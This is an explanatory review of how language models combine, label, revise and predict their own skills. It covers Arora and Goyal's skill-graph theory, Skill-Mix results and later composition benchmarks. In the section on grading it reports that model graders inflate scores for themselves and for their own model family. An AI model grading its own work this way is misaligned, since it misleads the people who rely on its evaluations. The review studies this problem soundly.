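# How language models compose, refine and introspect on their own skills

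## What a skill is, and what it means to operate on one

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. People use such models to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out tasks with many steps. Abilities such as arithmetic, translation and working out what a pronoun refers to all come from the same training instead of being built in one at a time, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a given model can do. Many of them describe the result as a collection of skills. A skill, in this broad sense, is a reusable ability that many tasks draw on. Long division, for example, is useful for both filling in a tax return and adjusting a recipe.

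Since about 2023, some researchers have gone beyond testing language models' skills one by one and studied what models can do with those skills. They ask a model to combine two skills, name the skill a problem requires, write a skill down for later use, correct its own work, or predict where it will succeed. Much of the interest is in whether a model that does these things well has a further ability or is only good at the underlying tasks. The answer depends partly on what counts as a skill, and the literature uses the word in at least four ways.

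### Four working definitions

The most abstract definition comes from Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They divide written language into pieces of a paragraph to a few pages, and assume that understanding each piece takes a handful of skills from a long list, which need not be written out. Multiple-choice questions test this understanding. One of their examples is a sentence by Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To say who feared violence, a reader must work out what "they" refers to, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. Each skill then becomes a statistical task, in which a model answers questions about texts drawn at random from all those that need the skill. Its competence at the skill is one minus its error rate.

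The same method covers a pair of skills, or a larger group, if one draws only texts that need all of them. Competence at a combination is therefore measured on the same scale as competence at a single skill, and Arora and Goyal never have to define combining. The measure is crude, because a wrong answer about a text that needs five skills counts against all five, even if the model applied four of them correctly. It therefore gives only a lower bound on competence. No one can run the test directly, because the list of skills is hypothetical. The definition is useful for proving theorems but much less useful for examining a particular model.

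In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor. They chose skills with a Wikipedia entry or listing, reasoning that every current model's training data would include them. Each skill has a name and a textbook definition, which an examiner can include in a request. In the paper's example, the request is for at most two sentences about sewing that show a metaphor, a red herring and modus ponens (the argument "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). The answer opens with an "if" about needles and melodies, then turns to birdsong. A grader gave it a point each for the metaphor and the red herring but none for modus ponens. The answer has the "if" but never asserts P or draws the conclusion. Naming the skills lets researchers measure how many a model can show at once, a number usually written k, and see which ones it left out, though someone still has to judge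 whether, for example, a sentence contains a metaphor.

No such judgement is needed when a skill is a function, a rule that turns an input into one definite output. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a skill as the ability to work out the result of a text transformation f(x) from x. Suppose that f reverses a word and g doubles its last letter. Then f turns "stop" into "pots", and g turns "pots" into "potss". Working out f(x) alone is an atomic task because it takes one application of one skill. Working out g(f(x)) is a composed task, which chains or merges several skills. A program can check either answer exactly. Unlike with metaphor, the experimenters also know which functions the model learned beforehand and which combinations it has never seen, because they control both.

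A model may know both f and g and still fail to compose them, because it can pass g the wrong string. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates skills, which it treats as local operations, from "routing mechanisms", which determine where each intermediate result goes. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives the practical example of looking up the weather, searching a database and updating a calendar. These are separate calls to separate tools, and the harder problem is arranging them so that each result determines the next step. Functions on strings differ greatly from most of what people want models to do, however, and more evidence is needed to know whether findings about them carry over.

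In research on agents, which are language models that act through tools, a skill can lie outside the model. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable package of files for a class of tasks. The package must include a document of instructions, called SKILL.md, and may include scripts, templates and worked examples. The agent loads the skill file through its harness, the software that connects the model to files and programs. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) reports that every major harness shipped with such packages by late 2026. Researchers can measure the contribution of this kind of skill by running the same agent on the same task with and without the file and subtracting one score from the other. *SkillsBench* also divides the gain by the room left for improvement, so a rise from 40% to 55% closes a quarter of the remaining gap.

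A finding about one of these things may not hold for another. A model that chains string functions without error may write poor metaphors, and an agent may complete a task by following a written procedure when it could not do the task without one.

### One equation and what a model can do with it

Kong and colleagues use the equation 2(x + 3) = 14 as an example. Dividing both sides by 2 gives x + 3 = 7, so x = 4. First-order performance is how well a model does a task like this one, and scoring it means comparing the model's answer with 4.

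A second-order ability operates instead on a skill or on a piece of the model's own work. Naming a skill is perhaps the simplest example. A model asked which skill the equation needs might reply "linear equations". A short name like this is a skill label. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 sort a collection of school mathematics problems, and "linear_equations" was among the labels it produced. In principle, a model could name the skill correctly and still get x wrong, or find x but label the problem as geometry.

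The skill can be combined with another by making the solution the side of a square and asking for the square's area. The model must solve the equation and then apply the area formula to get 16. This takes two skills, so k is 2. Composition, the use of two or more skills together in one task, is hard to classify as an operation on skills because, once someone has written the composed problem, solving it looks much like first-order performance on a longer task. Researchers want to isolate the part of performance that isn't explained by how well the model does each step alone.

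Revision needs a flawed draft. Suppose the model multiplies only the x by 2, writes 2x + 3 = 14 and gets x = 5.5. Putting 5.5 back into the original equation gives 17, not 14. A successful revision finds the faulty line, changes it to 2x + 6 = 14 and leaves the correct steps alone. The source of the feedback also matters. A marking program that reports a wrong answer supplies external feedback, which is information about the answer's quality that did not come from the model that wrote it. If the model substitutes 5.5 itself and detects the mismatch, it has evaluated its own work.

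In prediction, the model estimates its chance of solving a problem before it tries, such as a 90% chance of finding x in an equation. Many problems are needed to judge that estimate, since one equation cannot show whether it was good. Calibration is whether about nine in ten of the model's 90% predictions come true, and sensitivity is whether its confidence is higher on the answers it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

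### Metacognition in people and in papers about models

Psychologists have studied abilities of this kind in people since the 1970s, under the name metacognition. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, describe a classroom example from the opening of John Flavell's well-known 1979 paper. Older and younger children studied for a while and said they were ready. The older children usually recalled everything, but the younger children usually did not. The younger children may have had weaker memories, but they had also overestimated how much they could recall.

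Psychologists now commonly divide metacognition into three parts: knowledge, monitoring and control (Wu and Was, 2025, *Beyond the Prompt*). Metacognitive knowledge is what people know about cognition, including their own. For example, a student may know that algebra comes more easily to her than geometry. Monitoring is evaluating a mental process as it happens, such as judging how well one has learned a page. Control is regulating that process, for example by deciding to practise for another half-hour.

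In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) define monitoring and control using two levels. Remembering or reasoning happens at the object level, and the meta-level contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction. The object level has no model of the meta-level.

Bad monitoring can spoil sensible control. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. They stopped when they felt sure, but later recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, much as a specialist in optics examines how a telescope distorts instead of trusting the view through it. The same caution seems right for language models, which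 can learn from text how people talk about confidence whether or not they have any access to their own workings.

In the equation example, naming the skill draws on metacognitive knowledge, and predicting success is monitoring. Revision takes monitoring to find the error and control to act on it. Composition fits less neatly, because choosing which skills to combine resembles control but applying them in sequence does not. Didolkar and colleagues stay close to the psychologists' vocabulary. They use "metacognitive knowledge" to mean a model's own catalogue of the skills it applies to mathematics questions.

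Many other papers use the word "metacognition" less precisely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition. Authors often use the word for any reflection on an answer followed by revision, which is only loosely related to its meaning in psychology. Some use it for assessing whether a model knows something, and others for a model's ability to change strategy when a task's constraints change. Two papers can both report better metacognition without sharing any measurement, so it is safer to ask which operation the model performed, and on what.

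### Training and grading

Experimenters have several ways to change what a model does. The least invasive is to put in-context examples, which are solved problems, in the prompt before the new problem. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further to reproduce example answers word by word.

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model produces many attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model has no answer to copy, and the reward can be very sparse. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) gave a small model only a right-or-wrong signal on its final answer. Kong and colleagues stress that example solutions tend to show one standard route through a problem, so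 a learner can reproduce the route without working out which part does what. A model's own attempts vary, and the reward helps show which variations matter.

When no program can check the answer, researchers often have a second language model grade it using a marking scheme. In 2023, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat as graders and had people check samples. This method is cheap, but the grader's weaknesses affect the grades, and they found that some models graded badly. A model that grades its own drafts is also using one of the second-order abilities being studied.

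### Why a high score proves little

A stronger model usually does better on second-order tests too, and it can do so without any separate ability. Suppose one model solves 95 problems in 100 and another solves 60, and both always answer "yes" when asked whether they will succeed. The stronger model's predictions are right 95% of the time and the weaker model's 60%. The stronger model looks far more self-aware, even though neither model's answers help identify which problems it will fail.

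Composition has the same problem. If a task needs three steps and each succeeds independently of the others, a model with a 95% success rate per step completes about 86% of the tasks (0.95³), while a model at 80% per step completes about 51%. The gap grows from 15 points to about 35, even though the models don't differ in their ability to combine steps. Ability at the underlying task can also raise scores for naming and revision. A model that has solved the equation can read the label off its solution, and a strong model that starts again will often replace a wrong answer with a right one without locating the mistake.

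Psychologists faced this problem first. Katyal and Fleming argue that any secure measure of metacognition must control for first-order performance or model its effect. Questionnaires fail badly because they rely on the insight they are meant to measure. Someone with a poor memory and little awareness of it may rate that memory as highly as someone whose memory is good. Some evidence suggests that, at least in people, metacognition can be impaired without first-order performance. Studies from the 1980s suggested that certain brain lesions impair patients' judgements about their memory but leave the memory itself intact.

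The evidence for language models is thinner. Liu and colleagues found that larger models tend to score higher on measures of metacognition, but the comparisons cover few models, all either below nine billion weights or commercial and of undisclosed size. They also describe a study of reasoning models in which the best performers did not have the best sensitivity, though it tested only the manipulation of digits. Unaided strength evidently does not determine how much a model gains from a written skill either. In results from Li and colleagues using the same harness, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 41.1% of tasks unaided and gained 7.1 percentage points from skill files, while GLM 5.1 solved 32.7% unaided and gained 25.7 points. Showing that a second-order ability is separate from strength at the task requires a comparison whose result that strength cannot explain, such as one between models that solve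 equally many problems, or between a model's score on composed tasks and the score predicted from its atomic results.

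## Why a model can handle combinations it was never shown

A model that combines skills successfully may only be repeating a combination from its training text. A 2021 paper co-authored by the linguist Emily Bender called language models "stochastic parrots" that recombine what they have already seen without reference to meaning, as Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* recounts. Arora and Goyal set out to show that, under certain assumptions, a large enough model must also handle combinations missing from its training text. Mathematicians cannot yet predict from the training procedure what a model will learn, so the theory starts from a regularity in the results of training.

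### From prediction errors to misunderstandings

A model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its loss on a word is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the word that came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because writers can continue most sentences in several ways. The rest is excess loss, which Arora and Goyal attribute to misunderstanding. Chen and Arora (2024), in *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding*, give the example of a glass that falls onto a marble floor. Suppose people would write "shattered" next seven times in eight and "bounced" once in eight. A model that swaps the two probabilities misrepresents how glass behaves, and its excess loss on that word is about 2.1 bits.

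Excess loss falls predictably as models grow. Arora and Goyal use a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to a family of models called Chinchilla:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, and 1.61 is the unavoidable part of the loss. For a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.50, of which 0.89 is excess. Multiplying N and D by ten lowers the loss by less than a fifth, to 2.05, but halves the excess to 0.44.

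To connect this with comprehension, Arora and Goyal assume that a model's average loss on multiple-choice questions about a text tracks its excess loss to within perhaps 10%. They prove a related result only for artificial questions about whether the next word is on one list or another.

### The skill graph and its guarantee

The skill graph has a dot for every possible text and a dot for every skill, with a line from each text to each skill a reader needs to understand it. Arora and Goyal assume that each text needs exactly k skills, drawn independently at random, and that possible texts far outnumber skills. They count a text as an error if the model's total loss on its questions is at least 1/2. The model's competence on a skill is the share of that skill's lines that lead to texts not counted as errors.

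A model that makes errors on 10% of texts could fail constantly at a few skills and hardly ever at the rest. Nobody can describe how training influences which texts the model gets wrong, so the proof has to cover every possible set of errors. Averaging alone gives only a weak guarantee, that at least 80% of skills have no more than half their texts among the errors. If more than a fifth of skills each had more than half their texts among the errors, the lines between those skills and the error texts would make up more than 10% of all lines, but the error texts have only 10%.

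Random mixing improves on this, because each error text has lines to k skills and chance rarely sends most of those lines to the same few. The theorem uses four quantities:

- k is the number of skills each text needs.
- θ (theta) is the fraction of texts that are errors.
- α (alpha) is the fraction of skills that the guarantee leaves out.
- β (beta) is how many times the average error rate the remaining skills may reach.

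At least 1 − α of the skills have at most βθ of their texts among the errors, provided that

k · θ · KL(βα ‖ α) > H(θ)

Here H(x) = x log(1/x) + (1 − x) log(1/(1 − x)), with logarithms to base 2. It is the entropy, or uncertainty, of an event with probability x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

KL(x ‖ α) = x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α)).

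One side of the inequality comes from the number of ways to choose which of the T texts are errors, which is about 2^(H(θ)T). The other comes from how unevenly the error texts' lines could fall across skills. A particular set of skills that makes up a fraction α of the total should receive a fraction α of those lines, and the probability that it receives βα of them is about 2^(−kθT·KL(βα ‖ α)). If this probability is still tiny after multiplying by the number of choices, such an uneven split almost certainly doesn't exist, whichever texts the model gets wrong.

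If k = 8, θ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the entropy H(0.1) is 0.469 and kθ is 0.8, so the divergence must exceed 0.469/0.8 = 0.586. With β = 3, βα is 0.6 and the divergence is only 0.551. With β = 3.1, βα is 0.62 and the divergence is 0.62 × log(3.1) + 0.38 × log(0.475) = 1.012 − 0.408 = 0.604, which is enough. At least 80% of skills therefore have at most about 31% of their texts among the errors, compared with a bound of 50% from averaging alone.

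If each text needs 16 skills, the figure falls to about 24%. If each needs only two, no β satisfies the inequality for these values of θ and α. Arora and Goyal conclude that, at the same error rate, models should learn skills better from more complex text, though they knew of no scaling study that had separated texts by quality.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for a real model. If the average loss on the questions is δ, up to a fraction 2δ of the texts can be errors. Taken literally, the assumptions allow θ to be as high as 0.89 for the ten-billion-weight model above, and the inequality then guarantees nothing useful for 80% of skills. The theory is more informative about how competence changes with scale than about how competent a particular model is.

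### From single skills to pairs

Suppose scaling up halves the loss, so that θ falls from 10% to 5%. For single skills, the inequality now gives about 16% instead of 31%. To reach pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal shuffle the texts, join them two by two, and count a double text as an error if either half was an error. At most 10% of the double texts are then errors. Each double text needs 16 random skills, which can also be read as eight random pairs.

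If each pair counts as one composite skill, the inequality again has k = 8 and θ = 0.1. At least 80% of pairs therefore have at most about 31% of their texts among the errors, the same guarantee that single skills had before the loss fell. Halving the loss again gives this guarantee for groups of four. Each halving takes roughly ten times the weights and ten times the training text. Computation grows with the product of the two (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments*), so each doubling of the group size needs about a hundred times as much computation. These guarantees are lower bounds, and a real model may improve faster.

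### More combinations than text

Arora and Goyal illustrate the consequence with a language of 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. Three tenfold scale-ups bring the training text to 10 trillion tokens and should make the model good at most groups of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such groups. Even if every token began a separate text that needed 16 skills, and so contained 12,870 groups of eight, the training data would include fewer than one in ten billion of the possible groups.

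The argument fails when there are too few possible combinations. Quanta Magazine uses 1,000 skills taken four at a time, which makes a trillion combinations, and quotes the mathematician Sébastien Bubeck as saying that a model able to combine skills in this way "must be doing generalization". Ignoring order leaves about 41 billion combinations. Ten trillion tokens would make 100 billion texts of 100 tokens each. If each text used eight skills, it would contain 70 groups of four, and if the skills were mixed at random, the average group would appear about 170 times. For a model trained on that much text, success with four skills out of 1,000 would be weak evidence that it can handle combinations it never saw.

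Researchers measure scaling laws on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. If skills mix at random, nearly all the groups of eight skills in a new text are new to the model, so a model that rarely makes errors on new text must be handling new combinations. Arora and Goyal call this "slingshot generalization". They take models' good performance on new text from the scaling laws, without explaining it, and work out what it implies for skills.

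### How well the assumptions hold

Random mixing seems to be the hardest assumption to defend. One version of the theorem allows some skills to be more common than others, so a model becomes competent at combinations of common skills sooner, but the skills are still drawn independently. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* that skills depend on one another and that complex combinations follow a power law, in which a few are common and most are rare. They cite earlier work for the power law rather than measuring it, but they did get better results from fine-tuning models on combinations of related skills than on random ones. If they are right, much of any new text repeats familiar combinations, and a model could have a low average loss while failing at the rare ones.

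Evidence for the link between loss and comprehension is mixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On others it got worse, jumped or showed no trend, and the pattern for a single task could change with details such as the number of answer choices. These results make the theory a poor guide to any particular task, but they don't refute its assumption, which concerns an average over questions that suit each text and model. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite more favourable evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their training data is the same. Loss may therefore track overall ability well without showing which skills improve when it falls. Excess loss also can't be calculated from a model's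 results alone, because that requires knowing how unpredictable human writing is.

Errors in the scaling formula matter less, because Arora and Goyal's argument needs only the general shape of the curve. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit and found that the published formula did not match the data. They also calculated that margins of error as narrow as the published ones would require over 600,000 experiments, when Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) still confirmed the practical advice on how to balance model size and data. A different exponent changes how much scaling it takes to halve the excess loss (about eightfold at 0.34 and twelvefold at 0.28) but does not affect the regrouping argument.

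The theory also does not explain how a model combines skills internally. It measures competence on a pair of skills using any text that needs both, whether or not one skill has to act on the result of the other. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a study of arithmetic puzzles, found that success depended on how the operations fitted together as well as on how many there were. Arora and Goyal limit the guarantee to text like the training data, so it does not cover what fine-tuning on selected combinations might add.

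### Gradual gains or sudden ones

In Arora and Goyal's theory, competence improves gradually as models grow. Other theorists have kept the graph but added a model of learning, and they get sudden changes. Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, consider a learner that can pick up a skill from a text only if it already has every other skill the text needs. A text that needs only skill A teaches A, and a text that needs A and B can then teach B. With too few texts, learning stalls, but past a threshold each new skill makes others learnable until the learner has most of them. The threshold is about one text per skill when texts need three skills on average, and about 2.5 texts per skill when they need five. More complex text therefore makes learning harder to start, whereas in Arora and Goyal's theory it strengthens the guarantee.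 The two results are compatible because Arora and Goyal take the error rate as given, while Liao and colleagues derive it.

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, build on this process, which is equivalent to a method for recovering missing symbols in error-correcting codes. They derive the Chinchilla rule that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Arora and Goyal's theory and that of Liao and colleagues both assume this rule. Nayak and Varshney also propose that two skills become linked once they have occurred together often enough in training, and that a model can combine any two skills connected by a chain of these links. For example, a model that has seen A with B and B with C often enough can combine A with C, even if it has never seen those two together.

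Because links form chains, a few of them can connect many skills. Among 1,000 skills there are 499,500 possible pairs, but about 500 random links, an average of one per skill, are enough for a large connected group to start forming. At an average of two links per skill, about 80% of skills belong to the group, and a task that needs four random skills succeeds at least 40% of the time (0.8⁴). At three links per skill, that task succeeds at least 78% of the time. Performance on a task that draws on skills of varied difficulty improves more smoothly, because it averages over many thresholds, though it can level off between them. The weak point of this argument is the chain rule, which Nayak and Varshney assume without testing it on a language model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) extends the same kind of graph to the computation a model uses when it answers.

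In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which properties suit which things, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. Performance on several narrower tasks began to rise suddenly once the networks had learned these structures. The artificial language is far simpler than English, and a large model that learns thousands of structures at different times could still improve smoothly overall.

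*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) followed language models through pretraining, the initial training on general text, and found that they reliably acquired composed skills after the component skills. That order fits both Arora and Goyal's theory and the threshold theories. Unlike the threshold theories, Arora and Goyal's predicts that the number of skills a model can combine doubles with each tenfold scale-up. Chen and Arora consider this prediction confirmed by Skill-Mix, the test that the theory inspired.

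## Testing whether a model can combine skills

In Skill-Mix, Yu and colleagues randomly drew k of 101 language skills and one of 100 topics, then asked a model to write a short text on that topic showing all k skills. They chose rare topics, such as beekeeping and dueling, whose names make up roughly one in a million words of printed text. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, and each can go with any topic, so developers cannot prepare a model for every question. Yu and colleagues also published only ten of the skills and ten of the topics to make preparation harder.

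### From prompt to grade

In one example, k is 4 and the topic is dueling. The skills are metaphor, self-serving bias, common-knowledge physics and statistical syllogism (an argument from what is usually true to a particular case). The prompt defines each skill and gives an example of it. The model can use at most k − 1 sentences, which is three here. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote in the voice of a duelist. In one sentence, the duelist calls the fight a "dance with steel" (metaphor) and is as sure of winning as of a dropped object landing (physics). The duelist then claims to be nimble, like most duelists of such renown (syllogism), and says that only an uneven battlefield could bring defeat (bias).

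An answer can earn one point for each of the k skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the sentence limit, for a maximum of k + 3. GPT-4's draft about the duelist was four sentences long, which broke the limit, so it could earn at most 6 points out of 7. GPT-4 fixed the length when asked to check its work. The sewing answer described earlier scored 4.5 out of 6, with two points for skills, half a point for topic, and one each for sense and length.

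A model answers each question three times. The grader marks each answer three times, and a majority vote decides each point. Only the best of the three answers counts, and the main measure is the share of questions on which it earns full marks. The results below are from 2023, with GPT-4 as the grader and 100 questions for most models at each k.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
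| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42% | 22% | 9% | 8% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 27% | 0% | 3% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The questions are hard for people too. Yu and colleagues tried six with k = 4 and took more than seven minutes each on average.

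These results give only partial support to the doubling that Arora and Goyal's theory predicts. The cleanest comparison is among the three LLaMA-2 models, which Meta trained on the same text. Yu and colleagues judge that scores collapse at k = 2 for the smallest model and at k = 3 for the other two. More weights helped, but the theory's scale-up also requires ten times as much training text. The comparison therefore tests whether larger models can combine more skills, but hardly tests the predicted rate of improvement.

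Some models ranked much lower on Skill-Mix than on public leaderboards. Falcon-180B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses exam-style questions, but did worse on Skill-Mix. Xwin-LM-70B had just overtaken GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, which scores a model by how often GPT-4 prefers its answers to an older model's, but it did only about as well as GPT-3.5-turbo on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues suspected that developers had trained models for the leaderboards at the expense of general ability. That is plausible, but the rankings would also differ if the tests measured different skills.

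### How new the combinations were

Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of GPT-4's successes went beyond its training text. They counted a success as new if no training text showed the same skills on the same topic. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training text, so they used RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. First they set aside 17 skills that appeared in at least 5% of passages. GPT-4 then judged thousands of random three-sentence passages for the remaining skills and the topics. The average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%, and the collection held at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with a given topic and five given skills is at most

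0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

At most about 7% of such combinations should therefore appear anywhere in the collection. Under the strictest grading, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination that had appeared, more than a third of its successes would be new. For k = 6, the bound is 0.1% and GPT-4 scored 8%, so nearly all its successes would be new.

The estimate for k = 5 is fragile. Only about 39 in 100 random draws of five skills avoid all 17 common ones, so a score of 12% represents about five successful questions. One fewer would have lowered the score to roughly the level the claim requires. If GPT-4's training text were ten times larger than RedPajama, the bound would rise to 70% and the argument would fail. The k = 6 estimate would still hold, but it depends on two or three successes. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs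 of skills, and if certain skills tend to occur together, some combinations are more common than the formula predicts.

The calculation also depends heavily on the rare topic. Without it, the same formula allows about 31 passages for each set of five skills, so GPT-4 may well have seen the five skills together, just never in a text about beekeeping. The calculation makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was copying whole answers, but it doesn't show that the sets of skills were new to it.

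### What else affects the score

Scores depend heavily on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat earned full marks on 28% of questions at k = 2 when GPT-4 graded it and on 90% when it graded itself. It also graded smaller models in its family generously, and the GPT models showed a weaker bias of the same kind. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), a study of fine-tuning on Skill-Mix texts, found that Claude 3 Opus gave higher marks than GPT-4, though the trends were the same with both graders. Human graders also disagree. When five language researchers graded five answers, they differed from one another about as much as GPT-4 differed from their average.

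A model can also gain points by naming a skill outright, for example by writing that a duelist uses "spatial reasoning". When Yu and colleagues gave no credit for this, GPT-4's score at k = 5 fell from 36% to 24%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's score at k = 4 fell from 8% to 1%. Common skills are easier to include and sometimes appear by accident. Removing the 17 common skills as well lowered GPT-4's score at k = 5 from 24% to 12%, but made no real difference at k = 4.

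In Skill-Mix, the model also receives a follow-up prompt to review and improve its first answer, and the second answer can be much better. A high score may come from combining the skills well at the start or from finding and adding a missing one during revision. Yu and colleagues found that stressing improvement in this prompt raised GPT-4's scores but slightly lowered those of the LLaMA-2 models above k = 2, so they kept an earlier wording for those models. Grading the first drafts too would be necessary to separate refining from combining.

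### The product baseline

Scores should fall as the number of skills (k) rises, even if a model has no trouble combining them, because each step adds another chance of error. If a model gets each of five steps right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it should complete the whole chain about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Only a score below that suggests a problem with combining skills.

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, applied this baseline to pairs of school mathematics problems. In one pair, the first problem asks how many female unicorns live in Scotland, and the answer, 6, becomes the volume of a locker in the second. If a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems alone and S₂ of the second, then

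gap = score on the pairs − S₁ × S₂

Most of the models tested had a negative gap, which was 2 to 12 times worse for cheap models than for expensive ones from the same family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved more than 80% of a set of competition problems but fewer than 60% of the much easier pairs. When a second problem was present, models often overlooked details such as the word "each".

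Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives a misleading baseline when the steps are not independent. Suppose that steps never fail in four-fifths of tasks and succeed 75% of the time in the rest. The average step succeeds 95% of the time, which gives a baseline of 77% for a chain of five. But the failures cluster in the hard tasks, so the chain should succeed about 85% of the time. A model that scored 77% would match the baseline and still have a problem combining skills.

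A model's mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as words came in. Qwen3-32B got nearly every first step right, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes. Accuracy on each step fell as the chain went on. When the researchers put wrong totals in the earlier turns, later accuracy fell further, so the errors caused some of the decline, not just the length of the conversation. Models that reason at length before answering didn't show this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

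Allowing repeated attempts also distorts the baseline. If a model solves each of two problems half the time and has three tries, it will solve each at least once 87.5% of the time, and the product of those rates is 77%. But it will solve both in the same try only 58% of the time, even if it combines them perfectly. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the product is always higher than the rate of solving both in the same try if there are at least two tries and the model is not certain to solve or fail either problem.

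Skill-Mix counts the best of three answers, so its scores need the same correction. The published scores start with pairs of skills (k = 2), so the success rate for single skills has to be inferred. GPT-4's 94% on pairs seems to imply 97% per skill and an expected score of 86% at k = 5. After correcting for the three tries, it implies about 78% per skill in a single answer and an expected score of 64% at k = 5. GPT-4 actually scored 36%, which is still much lower, but this rough calculation assumes that all skills are equally hard and that the model always earns the three other points.

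### Combining in newer models

The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published Skill-Mix scores. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) used Skill-Mix's ten public skills, but only to study how Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, acquires new ones. Researchers have tested stronger models on successors to Skill-Mix, most of which replace creative writing with tasks that have checkable answers.

The closest successor is Skill²-Bench, which Arora helped create. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which covers 558 skills in nine domains, including mathematics, coding, planning and creative writing. Each task has 2 to 10 steps. Each step comes from a different domain than the one before, and later steps depend on earlier answers. The paper compares accuracy on single-skill questions with accuracy on these steps. Across the five largest domains with checkable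 answers, accuracy fell from 81.7% on single-skill questions to 76.3% on the steps for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 72.8% to 68.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 75.0% to 70.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. For the small Qwen3-4B, it fell from 28.4% to 15.8%.

These are averages over individual steps, so they don't fall merely because a task has more steps. But a wrong answer can still cause errors in later steps that depend on it, and the comparison doesn't separate these errors from trouble switching skills. He and colleagues did find direct evidence of trouble switching. Models tended to carry over the previous step's skill and answer format, such as giving a short number after a geometry step when the next step required a long passage about a theme. Among the strongest models, choosing the wrong skill roughly halved accuracy on that step.

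Performance can fall even when the tasks are unrelated. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model had solved in three out of three attempts when given each one alone, then put several in one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy per question fell by about 7 percentage points when the prompt contained ten difficult science questions. No answer depended on another, so an error on one question could not cause errors on others. The model probably reasoned too little about each question. In the open models the researchers examined, the amount of reasoning per task shrank roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Tasks that needed long reasoning failed first, while those that needed little were still solved. The drop is therefore better evidence of how a model divides its effort than of whether it can combine skills.

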